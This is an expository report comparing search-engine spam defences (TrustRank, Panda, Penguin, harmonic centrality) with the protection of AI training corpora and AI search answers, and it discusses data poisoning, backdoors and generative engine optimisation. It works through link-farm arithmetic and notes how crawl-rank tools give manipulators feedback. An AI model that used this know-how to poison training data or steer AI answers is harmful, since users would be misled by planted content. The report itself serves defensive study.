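# Lessons from Search Engine Spam for Protecting AI Training and Retrieval Data

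## How search engines, training corpora and AI assistants choose web pages

Search engines, language models and AI assistants all depend on the open web, where anyone can publish a page. A search engine finds pages and ranks them in answer to a query. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the web. Many assistants also search the web while the user waits and answer from the pages they find. All of these systems have to select from so many pages that people can check only a small fraction of them, and those who want sales or influence try to get their own pages selected. Search engine companies have fought such attempts since the mid-1990s.

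Web spam is pages, text and links that people make to gain a place in search results that the content does not merit. Early versions were crude. The online computing dictionary FOLDOC, in its entry for *spamdex*, quotes the journalist Andrew Leonard on the summer of 1995, when a site owner could get noticed in search engines such as Lycos by typing the word "sex" a thousand times at the bottom of a page. The earliest recorded use of "spamdexing", from "spam" and "indexing", is in an article by Eric Convey on pornographic sites in *The Boston Herald* of May 22, 1996. Search Engine Watch's *Search Engine Spamming Articles* dates its compiler's coinage of "search engine spamming" to the first months of that year. Academic interest came later. Andrei Broder, then chief scientist of AltaVista, coined "adversarial information retrieval" at a meeting in 2000, according to *The Very Large Collection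 and Web Tracks* (Hawking and Craswell, 2004). Information retrieval is the study of finding documents in large collections, and Broder's phrase covers collections in which some authors are working against the system.

Researchers usually divide web spam into content spam, link spam and cloaking, a division that *Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2011) traces to a 2001 taxonomy. Content spam manipulates the words of a page, such as by repeating a search term or stitching together copied sentences. Link spammers create links to raise a page's rank, because search engines treat a link as a kind of endorsement. Cloaking means sending one version of a page to the search engine and another to human visitors. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) separates techniques that boost a page from techniques that hide the boosting, such as cloaking. Spammers began with content,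 moved to links when search engines started to count them, and then planted links in user-generated content such as comments, forum posts and wiki pages.

### A page in a search engine

Suppose a hearing aid maker publishes a page that poses as an independent comparison and ranks the maker's own model first. Before a search engine can show the page, a crawler, a program that downloads web pages, has to find it. Google's guide for site owners describes three stages: crawling, indexing and serving. The web has no central register, so Google's crawler finds new addresses in links on pages it has already visited and in lists that site owners submit. It downloads the page and runs any scripts on it, as a browser would. Google's software then analyses the text, groups the page with others of similar content, and picks one page from each group as the version to show. Many pages do not get through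 all three stages, some because of low quality, and Google does not guarantee that any page will. Even so, Google says its index holds hundreds of billions of pages.

Ranking comes last. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe it as a combination of relevance, how well the text matches the query, and importance, how popular the page is regardless of the query. A classic measure of relevance multiplies two quantities for each word that the page and the query share, and adds up the products:

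score(page, query) = Σ TF(word) × IDF(word)

Term frequency (TF) is the number of times a word appears on a page divided by the total number of words on the page. Inverse document frequency (IDF), in its simplest form, is the number of documents in the collection divided by the number that contain the word, so rare words count for more. In the paper's example, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words and appears in 4 of 40 documents. TF is 0.2 and IDF is 10, so the page scores 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the query "apple". A spammer has little control over IDF but can raise TF by repeating the word. Adding ten more copies of "apple" brings it to 16 of 40 words, which raises TF to 0.4 and doubles the score without adding any information about apples.

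This trick was no longer enough once search engines used measures of importance such as PageRank, which scores a page by the links that lead to it. These measures also gave spammers a reason to create link spam. Google now uses hundreds of factors to rank pages. Spammers do not know the formula, and Castillo and Davison argue that their best strategy is to manipulate any signal they believe a search engine uses.

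On this route, a manipulator needs a high rank. Spirin and Han's *Survey on Web Spam Detection* cites research in which users requested only the first page of results for 85 percent of queries and clicked only the first three to five links. Low earnings per sale also make a high rank necessary. Castillo and Davison reproduce Amit Singhal's estimate of what spammers expected to earn in 2005, which was a few dollars for each sale they referred to Amazon or eBay, about $6 for a sale of Viagra, and $20 to $40 for each new member of a pornographic site. At those rates, a spammer needs millions of page views. Spam is therefore concentrated among the top-ranked pages. Studies put its share of the web at 6 to 22 percent, but when one group of researchers ranked 100 million pages by PageRank, 11 of the top 20 had got there by manipulation.

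Plenty of honest site owners also want to rank higher. Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the practice of changing pages or links to achieve this. Search engines tolerate much of it, but "black-hat" SEO breaks their rules. Researchers disagree about where acceptable SEO ends and spam begins. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina count as spam anything that lifts a page's rank without improving its true value, and so judge most optimisers of their day to be spammers. Castillo and Davison call the boundary fuzzy. They also warn against equating spam with poor quality, since a page can have either without the other. For example, Google temporarily removed the car maker BMW's German site from its index in 2006 for breaking the rules, although the site was clearly not worthless.

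### The same page in a training corpus

Many developers of language models start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web crawls that a non-profit publishes as dated snapshots. If a snapshot includes the hearing-aid page, the developer's software strips out menus and other clutter, applies simple rules to discard unsuitable text, and removes duplicates. It often then scores the remaining text with a classifier, a small model that sorts documents into categories. *FLUX*, which describes one such pipeline, finds that existing pipelines share largely the same core design, so a page that passes one developer's filters has a fair chance of passing another's.

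Filtering can remove most of the pages collected for a training corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025), which presents an open language model, describes reducing 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl to 38.7 billion, about 15 percent. The filters removed documents that were very short or very long, had too few letters and digits, repeated themselves heavily or were not in English. Little of this work is meant to catch deception. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which presents another language model, describes blocking domains already known to be malicious and screening text for content that the developers' policies prohibit, but a disguised advertisement for hearing aids would normally pass both checks.

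A fluent sales page of ordinary length, on a domain that no blocklist contains, would probably pass all of these checks. The classifier may not stop it either, because "quality" has a narrow meaning in this field. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines it as a classifier's prediction of how useful a document will be for pretraining, which is itself a stand-in for the trained model's results on benchmark tests. A well-written page with a hidden commercial motive can score high on that measure. Castillo and Davison's distinction between spam and quality applies to corpora at least as much as to search.

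Here the manipulator only needs the page to be included. It does not have to outrank other pages, and no user has to click on it. Placing documents in a model's training or retrieval data to change what the model says or does is called data poisoning. The change may be a favourable opinion of a product, or a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Inclusion does not guarantee an effect. One document among tens of billions may not change the model, and only experiments can settle how many an attacker needs.

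### The same page in an AI answer

An AI search product is a consumer service that searches the web and writes an answer with links to its sources. The searching step is called retrieval, which means fetching documents when a question is asked so that a model can use them. Google says that in its AI Overviews and AI Mode, a model first turns the user's question into several related queries, which it calls "query fan-out". For a question about a lawn full of weeds, the extra queries might concern herbicides, removal without chemicals, and prevention. Google's ordinary ranking systems fetch pages for these queries from its ordinary search index. The system then reviews specific information in the pages and writes a response with links to pages that support it. Deep-research agents run many searches on one question and write a long report with citations.

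On Google's products, the third route depends on the first, because a page must be in the search index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet of its text before the AI features can use it. The hearing-aid maker also wants the system to select its page from those retrieved and repeat the page's recommendation in the answer. Either can happen without the other. An answer may link to the page for a technical detail but recommend a rival's product, or it may recommend the maker's product because forum posts praised it, without linking to the maker at all. Fan-out probably gives the manipulator some extra opportunities, since a narrow query that few people would type may have few good pages competing for it. Google treats mass-producing pages for such queries as a breach of its spam policy when the main purpose is manipulation.

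There is already a trade in generative engine optimisation (GEO), the writing or placing of content so that AI answers cite or repeat it. Google tells site owners that many GEO tricks do not work and that "inauthentic mentions" of a product around the web help less than people suppose, though it gives no figures. It still includes attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in its definition of spam. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, that wording dates from May 15, 2026, and extends existing rules without adding new ones. In *The Potential for Research and Development in Adversarial Information Retrieval*, Davison (2009) asked his audience to imagine an adversary who had nothing to sell but wanted to shift public opinion on some subject, and suggested that future attacks might target automatic summaries and question answering.

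Retrieval and training remain separate even within one company. In June 2026 Google began testing a control that lets site owners withdraw from its AI answers, and it promised in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that withdrawing would not affect their ordinary ranking. The control does not stop model training, as PPC Land's *AI Mode* points out. A page can therefore be excluded as a source from Google's AI answers and still be used to train a model.

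### Four differences that decide whether a lesson transfers

A defence that works in a search engine may depend on conditions that a training corpus lacks. Four conditions matter most.

| | Search engine | Training corpus | AI search product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do pages compete? | Yes, for a few top places | Hardly: any page that passes the filters can enter | Yes, first for retrieval and then for influence on the answer |
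| When does the manipulator see the result? | Once the page is in the index | Months later, if ever | Once the product retrieves the page |
| When can the defender undo the damage? | Quickly, by demotion or removal | In a later corpus and a later round of training | Quickly, for new answers |
| Does the user see the source? | Yes, before reading the page | No | Usually, but often after the answer |

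Search engines rank pages against each other, so better pages can push spam down to where few people look, even if nobody has identified it as spam. A corpus builder who accepts every page that meets a minimum standard lacks this defence. A hospital's excellent hearing-aid guide does nothing to keep out a disguised advertisement that also meets the standard. Developers can restore a little of the effect by giving some sources more weight than others.

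Quick feedback mostly helps the attacker. A spammer can look up a page's rank, change the page and look again. Hawking and Craswell thought this so important that they considered fixed test collections unsuitable for studying spam, because in real life spammers would respond to any counter-measure at once. Attackers who target training data get slower feedback. *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, published in April 2026, describes a model trained on Common Crawl data up to October 2025. Someone who planted a page in that last crawl would have waited about half a year to question the model, without knowing whether the page had passed the filters. The defender would also have spent that time without evidence of an attack. AI search products are much closer to search engines in this respect. Anyone can ask them a question and read the answer, and since June 2026 Google has given site owners, including any who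 are manipulators, reports on how often their pages appear in its AI features.

Search engines, training corpora and AI assistants differ most in how easily their operators can undo damage. *Adversarial Information Retrieval*, a 2007 overview in Computing Reviews, describes penalties that a search engine can apply to a page, from lowering it in the results to ignoring its links or deleting it from the index. Each penalty takes effect on the next search, and the company can reverse it if it was a mistake. An AI product that retrieves from the same index also benefits. Damage to a training corpus is harder to undo because old snapshots stay in use. The experiments in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, published in October 2026, used crawls from 2023 and 2024, which can still contain pages that their owners deleted long ago. Removing a bad document from the corpus also does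 not change models that have already learned from it until someone trains them further or replaces them.

Users can help defend against spam when they can see the sources. Someone who recognises a dubious site name in a list of results can skip it or report it to Google, which uses such reports to improve its spam detection. AI answers weaken this check but don't remove it. According to eWeek's *Google AI and the End of Search as We Know It*, AI Overviews appear above or near the ordinary results, and users often read the finished answer before seeing its sources. The article cites a 2026 study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, in which these summaries appeared for 13.7 percent of a sample of trending queries. When a model answers from training alone, users lose this check, because someone who doubts its praise for a hearing aid has no page to inspect and no site to report.

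## Link farms and the trust scores built against them

A link farm is a group of pages that a spammer builds to raise the rank of one or more target pages by linking to them. The best-known academic defence, TrustRank, starts from a few sites that people have checked and extends trust from them along links. Common Crawl also uses links to decide which pages to download, so the methods for faking and defending link scores affect what language models learn from.

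### What a farm gains

PageRank gives a page p the score

r(p) = c × Σ r(q)/out(q) + (1 − c)/N

The sum runs over the pages q that link to p, out(q) is the number of links on q, and N is the number of pages on the web. The damping factor c is usually 0.85, so each page passes on 85 percent of its score, divided equally among the pages it links to, and every page also receives a fixed 0.15/N. As long as every page has an outgoing link, the scores add up to 1, so the average score is 1/N.

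A link farm pools the fixed score that PageRank gives each page. Suppose a spammer makes 1,000 pages that nobody else links to, each with a single link to the target. In units of 1/N, the average page's score, each farm page scores 0.15 and passes on 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The target receives 127.5 from the farm and has 0.15 of its own, so it scores about 128 times the average.

The spammer can do better by having the target link back to all 1,000 pages, because the score that leaves the target then returns to it. If x is the target's score and b the score of each farm page, then

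b = 0.15 + 0.85x/1,000

x = 0.15 + 0.85 × 1,000 × b

Substituting the first equation into the second gives x = 127.65 + 0.7225x, so x = 127.65/0.2775, or about 460 times the average. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) proves that no arrangement of a single isolated farm gives its target a higher score. With k farm pages, the target's score is (ck + 1)/((1 + c)N), so doubling the number of farm pages almost doubles the score.

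Spammers can also combine farms. If two spammers with 1,000 pages each remove the links from their target pages back to their farms and have the two targets link only to each other, each target scores 851/N without either spammer adding a page. Some of these alliances are for mutual benefit, and in others a client pays a service provider.

Links from outside the farm can raise the target page's score far more than the farm itself does. If a page scores 10,000 times the average and one of its 20 links points to the target, the formula in *Link Spam Alliances* shows that this link adds about 1,530 times the average score to the target. A spammer would need about 3,300 more farm pages to get the same increase. Spammers cannot set the score of such a page, but they can try to get a link onto it, for example through a web directory or an unmoderated bulletin board.

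Search engines had several ways to find farms or weaken them. Castillo and Davison describe algorithms that look for groups of pages with unusually dense links among them, and for sites that gain links abnormally fast while a farm is being built. Another method computes PageRank several times with different damping factors. The rank of a farm's target changes sharply between runs because it depends heavily on score that circulates inside the farm. A search engine can also treat all the pages of a domain as one voter. Spammers then have to buy a domain name for a few dollars to add a voter, instead of creating another page for almost nothing.

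### Spreading trust from a seed set

*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) targets the fixed amount. It relies on "approximate isolation", the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones because their makers have little reason to. If this holds, a reviewer can check a small number of pages and infer something about the many pages they link to.

The first step is to choose candidates for the seed set, the pages a person will check. Trust flows outward along links, so the most useful seeds are pages from which many others can be reached. To find them, the method runs PageRank with every link reversed. This favours pages that link to many pages, which in turn link to many more. A person then works down the list and marks each candidate good or bad, and the good ones become seeds. Finally, a computer calculates a trust score t for every page:

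t(p) = c × Σ t(q)/out(q) + (1 − c) × d(p)

Here d(p) is 1 divided by the number of seeds if p is a seed, and 0 otherwise. The rest of the formula is the same as PageRank. Pages outside the seed set no longer receive the fixed amount, so an isolated farm of any size gives its target a trust score of zero.

Trust weakens with distance in two ways. Each step multiplies it by 0.85, and each page divides what it passes on among all its links. If a seed has ten links, each linked page receives 8.5 percent of the seed's score. If those pages also have ten links each, the pages they link to receive about 0.7 percent of the seed's score along each path. Gyöngyi and colleagues justify the division by arguing that people choose links less carefully when they put hundreds on a page.

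A seven-page example in the paper also shows how the method fails. A good page with no incoming links scores zero, while a bad page with a link from a good page scores 0.13, slightly more than another good page at 0.12. Under TrustRank, a farm can still amplify any trust that leaks in through an outside link, because the exchange of links between target and farm multiplies that trust by 1/0.2775, or about 3.6.

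### The AltaVista experiment

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on all the pages the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. They grouped these several billion pages into 31,003,946 sites and ran the reversed PageRank on them. Many of the top-ranked sites were spam, because spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a human-edited catalogue of the web, and so had pages with enormous numbers of links. Of the top 25,000 sites, the researchers kept the roughly 7,900 that were listed in at least one major web directory. Gyöngyi examined the best 1,250 of these and accepted 178 as seeds. He required each to have an identifiable owner, such as a university, company or government body, so that it would be less likely to deteriorate.

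For the evaluation, the researchers sorted all sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 buckets, each with 5 percent of the total score. The first bucket contained only 86 sites, while the last contained 5 million. The first author then judged 50 random sites from each bucket. Of these 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam.

PageRank alone ranked many spam sites highly. Almost 20 percent of the usable sites in its second bucket were spam, and the share reached 50 percent in the ninth and tenth buckets. When the researchers sorted the sites by TrustRank into buckets of the same sizes, the top five contained virtually no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank bucket fell by seven buckets on average, while most good sites stayed about where they were.

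The method worked much less well further down the ranking. In the eleventh TrustRank bucket, 31 percent of the usable sites were spam. A search engine that kept only the top ten buckets would have retained 55 percent of the good sites in the sample, and 14 percent of what it kept would have been spam, compared with 18 percent in the whole sample. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank could not separate the good ones from the bad. The researchers thought this acceptable because a search engine ranks such sites low anyway. The test may also be biased because one person both picked the seeds and judged the results, though he had studied how professional spam reviewers worked.

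### Why seed sets favour large communities

Every seed starts with the same amount of trust, so a topic with more seeds has more trust to distribute. Wu, Goel and Davison, in *Topical TrustRank*, show that this follows directly from the formula. Divide M seeds into topics, with mᵢ seeds in topic i, and let tᵢ be the score a page would get from that topic's seeds alone. The page's overall score is

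t = Σ (mᵢ/M) × tᵢ

If 90 of 100 seeds are about sport and 10 are about image processing, the sport seeds have 90 percent of the weight. A spammer who tricks a few sports sites into linking to a spam page may then get it ranked above legitimate pages on image processing. Popular topics also attract more spammers, so the bias tends to help them where they are most active.

Topical TrustRank calculates a separate score for each topic and adds the scores without weighting them. Wu and colleagues tested it on about 350,000 Swiss sites, of which a Swiss search engine had labelled 3,589 as spam. Their seeds were 20,005 sites from a directory with 20 topics. As in the AltaVista experiment, they divided the sites into 20 buckets and counted the spam sites in the top ten buckets.

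| Method | Spam sites in the top ten buckets |
|---|---|
| PageRank | 90 |
| TrustRank | 58 |
| Seeds divided at random, average of ten trials | 54.9 |
| Topical TrustRank | 42 |
| Topical TrustRank with finer topics, weighted scores and filtered seeds | 33 |

The 43.1 percent reduction that the paper reports, from 58 spam sites to 33, amounts to 25 sites, and the new method hardly affected the rest of the spam. Compared with PageRank, the total number of buckets that all labelled spam sites dropped rose only from 4,537 to 4,617. The random trials ranged from 46 to 74 spam sites, and since none did as well as the division by topic, they support the claim that topics matter. But the researchers acknowledge that equal treatment has a drawback, because it raises spam in small communities along with everything else there.

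Wu and colleagues found 95 labelled spam sites among the seeds, although directory editors had approved every one. Topical TrustRank's 20,000 seeds cover many more topics than TrustRank's 178, but that is too many seeds to check carefully by hand.

### Distrust, and Google's Penguin update

Distrust can also spread through links, in the opposite direction. Site owners control their own links but not who links to them, so a link to a known spam page is evidence against the page that carries it. BadRank, also known as anti-TrustRank, starts from known spam and follows links backwards. Castillo and Davison report that it has detected spam well in experiments. However, distrust seems to spread less far than trust. In a study Castillo and Davison cite, Guha and colleagues got good results by spreading trust over many steps but distrust over only one.

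A related measure, spam mass, estimates how much of a page's PageRank comes from spam. It takes the page's ordinary PageRank, subtracts a score calculated from a large and varied set of good pages, and treats the remainder as suspect. For the target of an isolated farm, the remainder is the page's entire PageRank.

Google released its own answer, Penguin, in April 2012. The ranking change targeted sites that broke Google's rules, including those against link schemes, and Google expected it to noticeably affect about 3.1 percent of English queries. Early versions demoted offending sites, which could not recover until the next update even if their owners had removed the bad links. In September 2016 Google made Penguin part of its continuously running ranking system and said that it would now discount spam links instead of demoting whole sites. When spam links are discounted, people who buy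 them waste their money, and rivals have less to gain from pointing them at an honest competitor. Google has not published the method, so outsiders cannot tell whether it resembles TrustRank.

### How spammers answered

Trust scores make a link from a respected site more valuable, and spammers tried to get such links. One method, described by Gyöngyi and colleagues, is the "honey pot", a site that holds a genuine resource, such as copies of Unix documentation, along with hidden links to spam. Honest authors link to the resource and unknowingly pass trust to the spam.

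Other spammers posted their own links in blog comments. In a paper in *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval* (Davison, 2005), Mishne, Carmel and Lempel call link farms fairly easy to identify from their structure, and comment spam harder to track down. Blogs had high link scores and let strangers post, so a spammer with a simple program could get links that a farm owner would have had to build thousands of pages to match. People now also plant posts on trusted sites to manipulate AI answers.

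Spammers could also buy links on reputable sites. Any of these algorithms would have difficulty handling a bought link, because in the link graph it looks the same as one an editor chose on merit. Approximate isolation assumes that owners of good sites have no reason to link to bad ones, but payment gives them one. The size of this market is hard to establish because buyers and sellers both have reason to hide it.

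Link spam that raises a site's search ranking can also affect AI search products that use those rankings. Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, reports preliminary figures from the marketer Brie Moreau, who found that sites ranked first on Google had a 46 to 48 percent chance of being cited in AI answers, against 19 to 20 percent for those ranked tenth. The figures do not establish that rank causes citation, since good pages may both rank well and be cited. A 2026 test of search spam, including link farms, on AI search products gives more direct evidence.

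### Links decide what Common Crawl downloads

Common Crawl has to choose among far more pages than it can fetch. Nagel (2023), in *Common Crawl*, a talk by one of the organisation's engineers, put a monthly crawl at about 3 billion pages, with links to more than 25 billion different addresses. The methods for choosing among them came from web search. From 2008 to 2012 the crawler used PageRank. From 2013 to 2015 the search engine blekko donated its rankings of 140 million sites, partly to help Common Crawl avoid spam and "the influence of excessive SEO". Since 2017 Common Crawl has used harmonic centrality, which adds up how close every other site is to a given one:

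H(x) = Σ 1/distance(y, x)

The distance from site y to site x is the smallest number of links needed to get from y to x. A site that links directly to x adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no path to x adds nothing. Common Crawl (2017) chose this measure when it released its first web graph, a map of the links between sites, and said that spam influenced it less than other measures.

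Farms have little effect under this formula. A farm of 1,000 domains that all link to one target adds 1,000 to the target's score. If the target instead gets one link from a central site that 50 million domains can reach in three steps, all 50 million can reach the target in four, and together they contribute 12.5 million to its score. Burns, who works for Common Crawl, also concludes that one link from a site in the web's core may do more than dozens from isolated sites. A single well-placed link can therefore undo much of the measure's resistance to farms, as it can with TrustRank.

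A domain's rank determines how many of its pages Common Crawl's crawler may take. According to Nagel, the limit in 2022 ranged on a logarithmic scale from 35 million addresses for a top domain to 1,000 for a domain that ranked below 64 millionth or had not been seen before. Common Crawl may have changed these figures since, but Burns (2026), in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*, confirms that harmonic centrality still sets the crawler's priorities.

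In October 2017, Common Crawl's crawler ran into a cluster of link spam sites and downloaded 56 million pages from 70,000 domains, 1.5 percent of that month's crawl. Links on those pages pointed to 320,000 domains and 2.5 billion subdomains. Common Crawl then limited the number of subdomains it would visit per domain and began to block the worst clusters. Nagel's method detects clusters through imbalances, such as a low-ranking domain with a huge number of subdomains or outgoing links. Once it has identified part of a cluster, it finds the rest by following the dense links among the cluster's members.

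The limits do not rule out a repeat, because 70,000 domains of the lowest rank, at 1,000 addresses each, could still supply 70 million pages. Preventing one therefore still depends heavily on blocking. The limits do force a spammer to buy more domains to get more pages in, which is the same principle as counting one vote per domain. Nagel accepts some spam, writing that "it's ok if some is contained in the data". That is reasonable for a public archive that aims to sample the web as it is, but it leaves whoever trains a model on the archive to remove the spam.

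There is less evidence that link farms can lift one site up the ranking than that they can get many low-ranked domains into the crawl. In Nagel's analysis of a 2021 web graph, ten of the twelve most suspicious domains ranked between about 33 millionth and 37 millionth, although each had hundreds of thousands of subdomains.

An independent comparison of crawl rankings also favours measures that count the sites supporting a domain. In *Unsupervised Domain Ranking in Large-Scale Web Crawls*, Cui, Sparkman and colleagues (2018) used two academic crawls, of 6.3 billion and 1 billion pages, and inspected the top 1,000 domains by hand. PageRank's top 1,000 included more than 30 spam domains, one of them in the top ten. Ranking by the number of domains exactly two links away left one spam domain in the top 1,000 for the larger crawl and two for the smaller. TrustRank, with automatically chosen seeds,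 did better than PageRank but much worse than the two-link count. Harmonic centrality also counts supporting domains at a distance, so the result is encouraging, though indirect, evidence for Common Crawl's use of it.

### From crawl rank to training data

People who sell search optimisation have noticed these rankings. Burns, who works in search optimisation at the software company Intuit, describes consultants who compare their clients' centrality with that of competitors and use the comparison to choose where to seek links. He reasons that a site with higher centrality is crawled more often, appears in more of the monthly archives, and so makes up more of the data that models learn from. He does not measure the last step, which is doubtful because developers remove duplicates, so ten captures of the same page may count once. A higher limit on the number of different pages crawled should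 matter more than repeated visits, but confirming even this would require an experiment that follows a site from a change in its links to a finished corpus.

The rankings do give manipulators quicker feedback than they could otherwise get about training data. Common Crawl's *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026) announced a public tool for tracking any domain's centrality and PageRank over time. A separate public index lists which of a site's pages each crawl has captured. Someone who buys links can therefore check within months, without querying any model, whether the crawler is capturing more of the site. They still can't see what the filters do with those pages or whether a model learns anything from them.

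Harmonic centrality measures a site's position in the link graph without relying on sites that people have vouched for, so it is closer to PageRank than to TrustRank. Common Crawl's software can also calculate trust and distrust scores. In *Page Rank in 2025* (Bertasi, 2025), a discussion on Common Crawl's mailing list, Nagel wrote that he had difficulty getting clean enough starting lists for both. Large good domains may contain links to spam, and spam sites disappear so quickly that last month's list is of little use. It is unclear whether any current developer uses link-based trust to build a corpus. The filters that Olmo 3's developers describe work on text, but many companies disclose too little about how they prepare their data to show whether they use link-based trust.

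TrustRank has a weakness as a filter for training data because it can leave most pages with no trust at all. On a crawl of 65 million pages, Wu and colleagues found that trust from 194,000 seed pages failed to reach about 80 percent of the pages. A search engine can tolerate this, but for a corpus builder those pages are most of the material, and discarding them all would remove honest personal sites along with the spam. Trust scores look more promising for deciding which sources to sample more heavily, since sources with a score of zero could still be included.

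The choice of seeds would also shape which languages and communities a model learns from. The reviewer in the AltaVista experiment set aside 43 of his 1,000 sample sites, mainly East Asian ones, because he could not judge them without a translation. English already accounts for roughly 41 percent of Common Crawl's pages, according to Burns's figure from June 2026, and reviewers who read mostly English would probably raise that share. Separate seed sets for each language, modelled on Topical TrustRank, could limit the effect but would require people who can recognise spam in every language the model is meant to learn.

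## Content farms and the filtering of text for search and for training

A page's author controls all of its text but only partly controls its links, yet the published pipelines for training data examine little besides text. Many of their filters derive from search engines' attempts to recognise spam by its wording, which began with detecting keyword stuffing.

### Keyword stuffing and the 2006 detector

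Keyword stuffing means filling a page with search terms, often in lists or out of context, so that it matches more queries. Google still forbids it and gives blocks of city names as an example. Readers can see stuffed text, so a spammer who overdoes it drives them away. Browsers did not display the keywords meta tag, a line in a page's code where site owners listed its subjects for search engines, so owners could write anything there without driving readers away. Spirin and Han report that heavy spamming led search engines to give the tag little weight or ignore it. Google (2009) described a site owner who adds a competitor's company name to his own tag, and said this had no effect on web ranking. By then Google had ignored the tag for years, and it still does not support it.

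Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, tested how much spam a program could recognise from a page's content alone. They drew a random sample of 17,168 English-language pages from 105 million that Microsoft's MSN Search had crawled in August 2004. They inspected each sampled page by hand and judged 2,364 (13.8 percent) to be spam.

No single property of the text was enough to identify spam. Longer pages were more often spam, but at almost every length most pages were legitimate. Pages with titles of 24 words or more were more likely to be spam than not, but only 1.2 percent of pages had such titles. Some spam pages had a high average word length because they ran words together, as in "freemp3", to catch searchers who left out the spaces. Half of the sampled pages with an average word length of eight letters were spam, as were all of those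 with an average of ten. Other features included the share of words inside links and the share of content that a visitor could see. The researchers also modelled how often each sequence of three words occurred in the whole collection. Castillo and Davison explain that spam pages were abnormally likely or unlikely under this model because their word sequences differed from those of ordinary pages.

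The final detector combined these features in ten decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about a page, with later trees concentrating on the pages that earlier ones had got wrong. It caught 2,037 of the 2,364 spam pages, or 86.2 percent. It misclassified 526 pages in all, missing 327 spam pages and wrongly flagging 199 of the 14,804 legitimate ones, a false positive rate of 1.3 percent. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 660,000 of the roughly 49 million legitimate English pages in the full collection.

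Such a detector may perform better than the result suggests, since MSN's crawler had already discarded some of the easier spam. It may not stay effective for long, however, because the spammers in the sample did not know what it looked for, and those who do could write titles of normal length.

### Content farms and Google's Panda update

Content farms could pass such tests without disguising their text. These companies published huge numbers of cheap articles on whatever people searched for and earned money from the advertisements beside them. The best known, eHow's owner Demand Media, used software to choose topics from search data and paid freelancers about $15 for many of its articles. The articles were often shallow and sometimes wrong, but people had written them in ordinary sentences, so their word counts and word sequences looked normal. Castillo and Davison describe other spammers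 who copied well-written articles and changed them slightly so that the measurable properties of their pages would resemble those of a good page.

In February 2011, Google responded to content farms by announcing a ranking change called Panda. The company asked outside testers whether they would, for example, trust a site with their credit card or follow its medical advice, and then built a classifier to reproduce their judgements. Panda also applied to whole sites, and Google warned site owners that poor pages in one part of a site could lower the ranking of the rest, including good articles. Each additional cheap article could therefore reduce a content farm's income from all the others.

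Google reported that Panda noticeably affected 11.8 percent of queries in the United States and dealt with 84 percent of the sites that users of a Chrome extension had blocked most often. The second figure is more informative because Google had not used the blocking data to build Panda. Sistrix, a German company that tracks rankings for a fixed set of search terms, estimated that several article sites, including Associated Content and Suite101, lost around 90 percent of their visibility. eHow escaped at first, but Sistrix estimated that it lost about two-thirds of its visibility in April 2011, when Google extended Panda to all English-language queries. Demand Media said that outside estimates were much too high. These figures show that Panda changed the rankings of many sites, but they do not measure whether people found better answers.

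Language models could later produce readable text far more cheaply than any freelancer. Google's older rule targeted automatically generated text, so Google had to establish how a page had been made. In March 2024 Google replaced it with a rule against "scaled content abuse", which applies when someone produces many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users, "no matter how it's created". The new rule covers AI-written pages, machine-translated copies, pages stitched together from other sites, and networks of sites meant to hide the scale of the operation.

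Google said that the new rule and a ranking update released with it had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45 percent. It published neither the data nor its definition of low quality, so outsiders cannot check the figure. The website builder Ian Nuttall, who was monitoring about 49,000 sites, found that 837 of them (1.7 percent) had disappeared from Google's index within days. The removals confirm that Google acted, but not that results improved. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024), the best outside study of search results, ended before the rule began. It followed 7,392 product-review queries on three search engines for a year and found that ranking updates reduced spam only temporarily.

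### A training pipeline, filter by filter

*Olmo 3* gives an unusually full account of how its developers filtered web text. They began with 104 crawls from Common Crawl, made between 2013 and 2024, and largely followed the method of DCLM, an earlier open project. Their filtering rules have much in common with those of FineWeb, a corpus that Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues built from the same archive and describe in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024).

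| Step in the Olmo 3 pipeline | Share of the original documents removed | Ancestor in web search |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of addresses | 0.9% | Bans on known spam sites; tests for odd host names |
| Length limits | 40.4% | Word counts |
| Limits on symbols | 22.1% | Tests for abnormal text |
| Limits on repetition within a document | 12.5% | Detection of keyword stuffing |
| Removal of menu and template lines | 2.8% | Measures of link text and visible text |
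| English only | 2.4% | Language detection in crawlers |
| Rules about suspicious sentences | 3.7% | Lists of phrases typical of machine-made pages |
| Deduplication | 11.5% | Fingerprints of copied pages |
| Quality classifier | None at this stage | Classifiers trained on labelled spam |

The blocklist removes documents from listed sites and documents with banned words in their addresses. Web spam researchers had also found addresses useful. Spirin and Han cite a study in which 80 of the 100 longest host names belonged to pornographic sites. A blocklist takes little computation to run but misses new domains.

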